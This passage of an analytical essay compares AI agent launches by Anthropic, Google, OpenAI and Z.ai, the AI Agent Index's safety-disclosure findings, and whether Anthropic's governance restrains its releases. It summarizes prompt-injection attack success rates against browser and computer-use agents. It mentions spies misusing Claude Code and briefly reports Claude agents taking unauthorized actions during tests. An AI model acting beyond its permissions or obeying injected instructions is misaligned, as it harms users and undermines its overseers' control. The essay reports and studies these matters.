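| Claude computer use | October 22, 2024 | 0 | Any developer with an account | A computer the developer supplied | Whatever the developer chose | Model card addendum |
| Project Mariner | December 11, 2024 | 50 | Trusted testers | The user's own Chrome browser | Purchases and some other sensitive actions | A section of the launch post |
| Operator | January 23, 2025 | 93 | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro | A browser on OpenAI's servers | Orders, emails and other significant actions | Its own system card |
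| Claude Code | February 24, 2025 | 0 | Developers with billing set up | The developer's computer | Edits, commands and fetching web pages | The model's system card |
| Codex CLI | April 16, 2025 | 51 | Anyone with a developer account | The developer's computer | Edits and almost all commands | The models' system card |
| Codex in the cloud | May 16, 2025 | 81 | Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers | An offline container on OpenAI's servers | Only the finished changes | Its own addendum |
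| Gemini CLI | June 25, 2025 | 121 | Anyone with a personal Google account | The user's computer | Edits and commands | The models' cards |

Other developers had released agents earlier. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 agent systems available by the end of 2024, the oldest from early 2023. Fifty of them specialized in software engineering or computer use.

The gaps between the three companies' launches are short compared with the time it takes to build an agent. Google is unlikely to have built Mariner in the 50 days after Anthropic's launch, and by mid-November OpenAI's leadership had decided to release Operator in January. Both companies were probably well into development by October, so the gaps mostly reflect when each company was willing to release.

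In five of the seven launches, the agent ran on the customer's computer or in the customer's browser. OpenAI hosted the other two, Operator and the cloud version of Codex. In a talk on Codex's safeguards, summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer, the speaker said it was close to the safest practical arrangement to run the agent in an isolated container and have it finish by opening a pull request (a proposed change for someone to review).

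Operator and cloud Codex were also the only two products that launched with their own safety documents. This probably has more to do with the models than with the hosting. OpenAI had trained a model specially for each product, while Codex CLI used o3 and o4-mini, which already had a system card.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rated catastrophic risk in their documents for computer use and Operator. Anthropic kept its model at ASL-2. OpenAI rated Operator's model Medium for persuasion and Low for weapons, hacking and autonomy. Its policy at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium or below. In the launch post for Mariner, Pichai and the Google DeepMind leaders mentioned extensive risk assessments but gave no rating.

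### Announcement, developer access and consumer access

Anthropic's lead depends on the measure used, so the next table gives the order of the three companies by several measures. For screen control, day 0 is October 22, 2024.

| Measure | Earliest | Next | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen control announced | Anthropic, day 0 | Google, day 50 | OpenAI, day 93 |
| Screen control open to developers | Anthropic, day 0 | OpenAI, day 140 | Google, day 350 |
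| Screen control open to some paying consumers | OpenAI, day 93 | Google, about day 210 | Anthropic, day 308 |
| Browser agent on the cheaper paid plans | OpenAI, day 268 | Anthropic, day 422 | Google, day 463 |
| Coding agent announced | Google, December 11, 2024 | Anthropic, 75 days later | OpenAI, 126 days later |

Anthropic was the first to offer screen control to developers. OpenAI followed almost five months later, but only for selected developers. But Anthropic was the last of the three to offer it to consumers, giving Claude for Chrome to 1,000 people seven months after OpenAI's Pro subscribers got Operator. Google was the first to reach consumers only if Mariner's trusted testers count as consumers, and people could not become testers just by paying.

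Anthropic first offered screen control to developers, the people best able to protect themselves, but it had no control over what those developers built for their own customers.

Google announced its coding agent, Jules, before Anthropic released Claude Code. It presented Jules alongside Mariner in December 2024 as an experimental agent that could take a reported problem on GitHub, plan a fix and carry it out under a developer's supervision. Claude Code was still the first terminal agent, because Jules worked through GitHub. Claude Code was also much easier to get, since any developer with billing set up could install it while Google was still testing Jules.

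Counting by release label changes less. Claude Code became generally available 87 days after its preview began, more than four months before Codex.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of what developers publish about their agents. It describes 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues released it in February 2026 and presented it that June, after peer review, at an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

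The researchers used AI research tools to draw up 95 candidates, consulted two experts on Chinese AI, and kept the agents that met three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** the agent could work toward a general goal, choose its own tools and change things on a computer with little supervision.
- **Impact:** the product or its developer was significant, for example because the developer was worth at least $1 billion.
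- **Practicality:** the public could use the agent for general tasks without software engineering skills.

The last requirement excluded agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI qualified because they can do other work by writing and running code. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat products (including these three), five work mainly through a browser or device screen, and 13 automate work inside businesses.

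Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each person handled the same fields for every agent, and a colleague checked the answers. The researchers used only public material and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the kinds of risk evaluated, the developer's own safety results, outside testing, benchmark performance, programs for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. About 8% of the other fields were empty.

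Business agents had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Developers had published no safety results of their own for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website.

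### Four system cards, or fewer

Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for four products: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These cards matter because an agent's behavior depends on its tools, permissions and memory as well as its model, so testing the model in a chat window cannot show whether the agent asks before deleting a folder.

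The count of four is generous. A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry refers to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card's section on misuse of agents is useful information about Claude Code, but the card is not dedicated to the product.

Google's card is specific to computer use, but much of its evidence comes from the ethics and safety evaluations already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the underlying model. Google says it also relied on further tests during development. OpenAI's two documents contain the most testing of the agents themselves. If only cards specific to these agents count, OpenAI has two, Google has one and Anthropic has none, although Anthropic has published detailed attack results for its browser agent elsewhere.

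### Disclosure and safety

Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields. This is a good result for Anthropic's openness, but it doesn't mean Claude Code was the safest agent, because the Index records only whether information exists.

An agent with a clean record would score lower on a count of completed fields in the AI Agent Index than one that criminals had used, because one of the fields is for known incidents. Claude Code's entry is complete partly because Anthropic had reported that spies used the agent to attack about 30 targets. The ChatGPT Agent entry has information in the other seven fields but no known incident, so it is one field short.

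Empty fields are just as hard to interpret. The AI Agent Index uses "none found" when its researchers could find no public information and "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A developer marked "none found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. The researchers can also miss things, as in the *Codex* entry, which lists no known incidents or vulnerabilities, though OpenAI had fixed the flaw that Check Point found in Codex CLI in August 2025.

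The Index shows a large gap in what developers publish about evaluation. Some of them surely do little testing, but we can't identify them from the Index. Leon Staufer, the lead author, goes a little further than this evidence allows when he says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that the Index reveals a "widening gap between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation".

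Publishing safety information is still useful. Outsiders could criticize the 11.2% success rate of attacks on Claude for Chrome only because Anthropic had published it, and a business choosing an agent can't weigh risks that nobody has described. But a developer can fill in a disclosure field with very little information. Casper and colleagues declined to turn the first Index into a scorecard, partly because companies might respond with "perfunctory, selective disclosure".

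That first edition shows that developers were publishing little about safety when Operator and Claude Code came out. Of its 67 systems, 47 had public documentation and 33 had released code. Developers had published a safety policy for only 13 (19.4%) and their own safety evaluations for five, and had reported outside testing for six. Most of the systems with formal safety tests came from a few large companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

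Claude's computer use did comparatively well among the agents in the AI Agent Index. Its entry lists the model card addendum and the outside testing, but gives "Unknown" for controls and guardrails, although Anthropic had described its new classifiers in the launch post. The index includes Project Mariner as an exception, because Google had announced it but not yet released it to the public. It does not include Operator, which OpenAI released 23 days after the cutoff.

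By the second edition, developers of half the agents had published some kind of safety framework, up from 19.4% in the first. This increase does not measure progress over one year, because the researchers changed the sample and rewrote most of the questions. The first Index covered a wide range of systems, 18 of them from universities, while the second kept only prominent products, whose developers are more likely to have a formal policy.

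### Why the injection rates can't be ranked

The companies have published more numbers on prompt injection than on any other risk. OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests, so their results cannot be compared directly. Attacks succeeded against Operator's finished model in 23% of OpenAI's scenarios and against Claude for Chrome, without added safeguards, in 23.6% of Anthropic's test cases.

Each company wrote its own attacks, and OpenAI chose ones that had fooled earlier versions of its model. OpenAI's figure leaves out the monitor that could pause Operator, while Anthropic's lower figure of 11.2% includes the extension's safeguards.

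Even the ranking of two agents can depend on the mix of attacks in a test. Suppose agent A falls for 10% of malicious emails and 40% of malicious web pages, and agent B falls for 20% of each. In a test with 80 emails and 20 web pages, A fails 16 times and B fails 20, so A looks safer. With 20 emails and 80 web pages, A fails 34 times and B still fails 20, so B looks safer. A company that designs its own test could get either result without meaning to mislead anyone.

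A company that reports results for one attempt at an attack that is easy to resist will have a much better number than one that reports results for ten attempts at a harder attack. The Decoder reported that in a public competition to attack AI agents, instructions hidden in websites, documents or emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. A single query got the agent to break its rules in 20–60% of cases, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference within one model, which rarely failed against direct attacks but did worse against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

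Comparisons within one company are more reliable if the test stays the same. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it repeated the earlier evaluation and left the monitor unchanged. OpenAI reported that the attacks' success rate fell from 23% to 20%. Because the attacks were the same, we can attribute the drop to the model or to chance. With 31 scenarios, three percentage points is about one scenario, so the drop could well be due to chance.

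The competition allowed a fairer comparison between companies because it tested many models against the same kinds of attack. Claude models held up best, including a small, older one, but none were immune. The results showed little connection between a model's size or general ability and its resistance to attack, so a newer or more powerful model is not necessarily safer. The newest Claude model tested was 3.7, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

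Customers use products, which add monitors, blocked sites and approval prompts to the model. To rank the products, an independent tester would have to attack each one with the same skill and number of attempts, and count the same outcomes as failures. The tester would also need to adapt the attacks to each product, since an attack written for Claude might fail against Operator even if Operator's safeguards were no better.

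### Launches by other developers

A Chinese company with no special governance structure released a similar agent six days after Anthropic. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, is a for-profit joint stock company in Beijing. The AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry dates the first release of AutoGLM, the company's agent for web browsers and phones, to October 28, 2024, 44 days before Google announced Mariner and 87 days before Operator. The entry gives only the date, so it is unclear how many people could use this first version.

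Z.ai launched a free AutoGLM agent in Beijing on March 31, 2025, when Operator still required a $200 subscription (Global Times, 2025). In December 2025 it open-sourced a phone version, including the trained models. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI open-sources AutoGLM* (2025), the agent could order food and book flights by tapping and swiping, and worked with more than 50 popular Chinese apps, including WeChat and Taobao. Anthropic could run classifiers on every request to its computer-use beta or shut the beta down, but Z.ai gave up that control over anyone who ran the open version on their own equipment.

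The Index entry lists three technical papers about AutoGLM, none of which mentions a risk evaluation, and it lists no outside testing. As a safeguard, the agent did hand control to the user for logins and payments, much as Operator did. The entry also describes the agent's cloud computers as sandboxed, although the entry's sandboxing field reads "none found". Z.ai had registered the underlying chatbot with the Chinese authorities, so regulators may have seen material that the public has not.

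Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's AutoGLM came with a published safety framework. The researchers had native Chinese speakers look for other frameworks, but cautioned that companies might follow standards without documenting them publicly. Kimi OK Computer, from Moonshot AI, and Manus, whose developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, each had information in only one of the eight safety fields.

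Disclosure was weak at the American startup Perplexity as well as at Chinese companies. Perplexity's Comet browser had as much autonomy as any agent in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, though Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection. Security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

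The Index includes no products from xAI, Meta or Mistral among its 30 agents or its listed candidates, so it provides no evidence about these companies. Of the developers it covers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported on safety most consistently. Google and Microsoft are ordinary publicly traded corporations, while Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. All four are large and have staff to write safety documents, which may explain their reporting better than their legal form does.

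## Does shipping first count against structural restraint?

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to offer developers an agent that controls a computer screen, and the first to offer a coding agent for the terminal. Its legal form and governing bodies are supposed to hold back releases that commercial pressure favors, so shipping first looks like evidence that they don't. How strong that evidence is depends on what people expect the structure to do, and there are at least three such expectations.

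### Three versions of the claim

The boldest is the delay claim, that the structure prevents or delays launches. Anthropic invited this reading in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy. It wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology without falling so far behind that its safety research suffered, and that these concerns drove its approach to corporate governance and deployment. If the delay claim is right, Anthropic should launch later than its rivals, at least when a product has a serious unsolved problem. But Anthropic released computer use first, with prompt injection unsolved, which counts against the claim.

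The care claim is that the structure makes the company launch its products more carefully, with more testing, stronger safeguards or fuller disclosure. Anthropic's public position is now closest to this claim. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". On this view, Anthropic can launch first as long as it is more careful than a rival would have been. The claim fails if companies without such a structure launch just as carefully.

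The evidence so far is mixed on whether Anthropic released its agents more carefully than its competitors. OpenAI's Operator protected ordinary users better than Anthropic's computer use did, and Claude Code launched without a safety document of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Anthropic did better on disclosure in the AI Agent Index. Google is a better comparison than OpenAI, which also has an unusual corporate structure. Of the three companies, Google ran the smallest trial of its first browser agent.

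The narrowest claim is that the structure binds only when a model could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic built its safety policy on this idea. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from the AI that people already use.

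If Anthropic was right that the models behind computer use and Claude Code were far from catastrophic, releasing those products can't count against the catastrophe claim. Releasing a truly dangerous model without adequate safeguards would count against it, as would loosening the rules just as the models approached the limit.

### What Anthropic had said about the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

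Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is the best early evidence that it would delay a launch, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its leaders made that decision more than a year before September 2023, when Anthropic announced the Trust and published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. By October 2024 Anthropic had both, and it released computer use before its rivals had anything similar on sale.

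Anthropic's written statements are narrower than the promise critics sometimes attribute to it, which is not to advance the frontier (the best that any AI system can do). In a 2023 essay, Anthropic described a policy of generally not publishing its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is too vague to test. In the same essay it argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, so readers had no reason to expect it to stay far behind.

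The stronger promises come from other people's recollections. In a 2023 comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user recalled an Anthropic employee recently saying that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Others who knew the company at the time remember a looser plan to think carefully about when to release.

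| Statement | Form | Did the agent launches break it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally don't publish research that makes models more capable (2023) | Written | No, since selling a product is not publishing research |
| Be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities (2023) | Written | Too vague to tell |
| Pause if safeguards can't keep up with the models (2023) | Written | No, since Anthropic rated the models at ASL-2 |
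| Stay near the front but not at the front | One employee's remark, secondhand | Yes, if the account is accurate |
| Release only "second-best" models | Impressions reported by critics | Probably, if the account is accurate |

The launches therefore broke none of the written commitments. The reported remarks deserve some weight because several people formed a similar impression, but nobody has published the exact words. If leaders gave that impression, Anthropic gained from it. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, where a promise not to speed up the race would have been attractive.

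The launches are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's written reasoning than with its written commitments. If publishing research can speed up AI progress, selling a new kind of agent can too, because rivals can see that it works and that customers will pay for it.

### The end of the pause pledge

Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

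Anthropic dropped a smaller commitment first. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs, which the current policy lacked.

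On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge itself. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

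Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company that pauses has a weak case for asking others to do the same. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at later levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments, may be impossible for one company to build. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive, speaking to TIME, questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

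Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that could dramatically speed up research in a field such as AI:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
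- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, falls between these. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also objected that the new policy has no checkpoint a model must pass before release.

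The policy does give the governing bodies one new role. If three rivals already sell models that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, Anthropic might argue that a fourth adds little to the danger. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report that contains it. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Requiring the Trust's approval gives some support to the catastrophe claim, because the Trust has a say where competitive pressure is most likely to distort a judgment about catastrophic risk. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release.

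The timing of the change counts against Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company was open about its reasons and about wanting to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But a pledge to pause is useful only if it is still in force when a pause is due, and Anthropic dropped this one before one was due. Under Anthropic's procedure, the board has to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. If the company followed it, the board and the Trust, which are meant to restrain the company, took part in removing one of its main restraints.

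### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety signed the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

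The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people who want AI to move faster. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) mentions one of them, Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. A few signatories run AI companies. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can share a dislike of Anthropic's branding, so the list of names is poor evidence about how the company's structure works.

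The statement doesn't mention computer use or Claude Code, but the agents strengthen its case. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that, in June 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Claude Code, which Anthropic had released as an ordinary product, became part of the process by which AI could start improving itself, which the company now considers one of the gravest risks in AI.

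The strongest case against Anthropic is that, whatever its structure was for, it behaved as an ambitious competitor would have. When it was small and had no product to protect, it held back a model that could have made it famous. Once it had customers, large investors and a race to win, it was the first to release two kinds of agent, even though it knew attackers could hijack them, and it left most of the protection to developers. Coding agents then became a large part of its business and sped up its own AI development. As its models approached the level at which its policy might have forced a pause, it rewrote the policy. There is no publicly known case of its board or Trust stopping any of this.

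A reputation for safety might even make a company bolder. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*). People who are sure they are the responsible ones may more easily conclude that their own launch is safe, and that it would be worse if someone else launched first. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

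### The case for competing

Anthropic's oldest reply is that a company must compete to have any influence. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on large ones, so in its view a safety organization without frontier models would be studying the wrong thing. Amodei adds a second kind of influence, the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had brought them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

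There is evidence that this sometimes works. Within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. But agents are a poor example, since OpenAI's later release to developers relied on much the same advice that its staff had reportedly criticized.

The argument also supports being competitive, but not necessarily being first. Anthropic may have needed a good coding agent to pay for its research, but it probably didn't need to release the first one. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others upward more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

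Another reply is that a company learns things from early release that it can't learn otherwise. Anthropic has long held that safety research needs constant contact with real systems, and it later used attacks from its browser pilot to train Claude. But the argument is weakened by the fact that in 2022 Anthropic had that contact with Claude, and did safety research on it, without releasing it. Some lessons do require customers, but Anthropic could have learned many of them from a limited trial.

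The most important reply is that the launches didn't test the structure. A restraint matters only when mission and profit conflict, and Anthropic judged in October 2024 that they didn't, because the model was weak enough for the stakes to be low. If Anthropic was right about the stakes, its board and Trust had no reason to intervene, and the launch doesn't show whether they would have stopped a more dangerous one.

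### Whether that reply could ever be proved wrong

Anthropic decides whether mission and profit conflict, so it can explain any launch as a case where they agreed and any delay as a case where they conflicted and the mission won. If we accept those explanations, no launch could count against the structure.

A broad idea of the mission makes this worse. If Anthropic believes the world is safer when it stays among the leading companies, then falling behind harms the mission, and nearly every launch that helps the business helps the mission too. The 2026 policy applies this reasoning to the pause pledge. The mission used to require a pause even at the expense of profit. Anthropic now argues that pausing on its own could also harm the mission, so the conflict between mission and profit has mostly disappeared without anyone having to resolve it.

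The reply can still be tested, but launch order alone is not enough. Internal records would be the best evidence. If they showed that staff warned in 2024 that computer use would probably cause serious harm, and that executives released it anyway to beat OpenAI, then Anthropic faced a conflict and chose profit. Serious harm of a kind Anthropic had foreseen would also count, though less clearly, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. A launch that broke a standard the company had set in advance would count too, but that test requires a number or a date, and Anthropic set neither for expanding its browser pilot.

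Claude Code's effect on Anthropic's own research shows how a judgment about stakes can look wrong later. In early 2025, few people would have called a terminal tool a step toward AI that builds AI. But most of the effect on Anthropic's research came from the company's own use of the agent, which would have continued even if it had never sold the tool. Releasing it to others may have sped up the field, but nobody has measured by how much.

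If the reply is right, Anthropic will also give up money when it does see a conflict, and in 2026 it sometimes did. Besides keeping Mythos Preview from the public, it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its agents took unauthorized actions during tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped work on new features. Only weeks earlier, the company had argued that it had no immediate need to pause.

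On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had found its classifiers for detecting misuse too weak for a more capable model. It also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause as covering new advanced models in general. Amodei called such delays costly and said this one could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

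These decisions make it hard to argue that Anthropic's mission and profit always agree. They are weaker evidence that its structure led to the decisions, because OpenAI also paused training in 2026 and shelved a finished model. Mills and Sabin list similar measures at both companies and add that "neither is stopping". Johnson presents the November delay as the company's decision and doesn't mention the board or the Trust.

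January could be a better test. If a competitor releases a stronger model over the winter while Anthropic's classifiers still fall short of its own standard, waiting will cost Anthropic much more than six weeks of sales. A further delay would be good evidence of restraint, especially if the Trust or the board had insisted on it against managers' wishes. If Anthropic lowered the standard and released the model, that would be strong evidence against the reply.

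### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a first-place launch should change someone's mind. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

Start with someone who thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's structure restrains its launches and that it doesn't. The odds of restraint are then 1 to 1. If the structure does nothing, Anthropic is like any other company, and with three companies in the race its chance of shipping first is 1/3. If the structure restrains it, suppose the chance falls to 0.2. Anthropic shipped first, so the odds change by the ratio of these two chances:

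0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6

The odds of restraint fall from 1 to 0.6. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so this person's probability of restraint falls from 50% to 37.5% (0.6 ÷ 1.6). The launch meaningfully lowers the probability of restraint but comes nowhere near ruling it out.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2 chance that a restrained company would ship first. The next table varies that chance and keeps the 1/3 fixed, for people who start out doubtful, undecided or confident about restraint.

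| Chance that a restrained company ships first | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 13.0% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 13.0% | 37.5% | 70.6% |
| 0.3 | 18.4% | 47.4% | 78.3% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 54.5% | 82.8% |

The 0.05 in the top row fits a strong form of the delay claim, that the structure stops risky launches. If that were true, Anthropic would almost never be first to release an agent that attackers could hijack, so the launch counts heavily against the claim. The care and catastrophe claims imply little about the order of launches, so under them the chance that Anthropic ships first stays near 1/3, and the launch hardly changes their probability. The bottom row fits Anthropic's argument for introducing computer use on a weak model. A company that believed this argument would be more likely than others to ship first, so its launch would slightly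 raise the odds of restraint.

Thompson's point has the opposite effect. If a company that trusts its own good intentions but has no effective restraint would ship first half the time, the ratio drops to 0.4 and someone who started undecided ends at 28.6%.

Anthropic was also first with a terminal coding agent. This launch should count for less than the first because the two weren't independent. The same managers released both within four months, and a good model helps a company launch either product early. Giving the second launch full weight would apply the ratio twice, for odds of 0.36 and a probability of 26.5%. The probability is therefore between 26.5% and the 37.5% implied by the first launch alone.

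The result also depends on whether we count the developer launch or the consumer launch. Anthropic was the last of the three to offer screen control to consumers. On the original assumptions, a restrained company fails to come first with probability 0.8 and an unrestrained one with probability 2/3. The ratio is 1.2, which raises an undecided person's probability that Anthropic is restrained from 50% to 54.5%. Choosing the developer launch because it makes Anthropic look bad, or the consumer launch because it makes Anthropic look good, assumes the conclusion.

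Three companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from their other differences, and two of the structures changed during the period, OpenAI's with its 2025 reorganization and Anthropic's when it went public. Anthropic's Trust was also incomplete at the time of the launches. Obsolete notes that it was due to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but that the company's website still listed only four directors in May 2025. The timing may also have had little to do with governance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act coherently as agents. By late 2024 all three companies had models that could just about do it, so we would expect shared technical progress to produce launches within a few months of each other, in an order that depended partly on luck.

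### Amodei's call for binding rules

During 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments with growing urgency to restrain his own industry. In June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wrote in his essay that Anthropic and other safety advocates had earlier focused on policies that kept options open, partly because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared.

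In September he proposed slowing the pace at which AI companies improve their models. His November essay outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred pauses in training to limits on computing power, because pauses reward companies for building safer technology, and that he suggested letting a federal center decide when a pause is warranted.

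Anthropic has in effect admitted that its structure can't be relied on to hold it back once holding back means losing the race. The company may be able to restrain itself and want a law for everyone else, and Amodei does write that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. But he also writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and Anthropic's 2026 policy says that it can't commit to its own recommendations unless others follow them. This admission undermines the strong form of the delay claim more than the order of the 2024 launches does, because it comes from the company itself.

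The admission has limits, because Amodei made some commitments without waiting for anyone. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and it will experiment with a two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. These steps put it at relatively little disadvantage in a race. He left a sustained slowdown, which would be a larger disadvantage, to coordination between companies and governments. A structure that can deliver minor or temporary restraint still has some value, but less than the early talk of staying behind the frontier suggested.

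Others doubt that Amodei should set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was ahead when he proposed slowing down. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A leader gains if everyone slows down together, so a call for rules is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a delay that Anthropic bears alone.

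OpenAI similarly argued in a June report that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic mean this, neither is asking the public to rely on its own board. A federal body with the power Amodei describes could order a pause whatever a company's legal form, and the order would bind Google and Anthropic equally.
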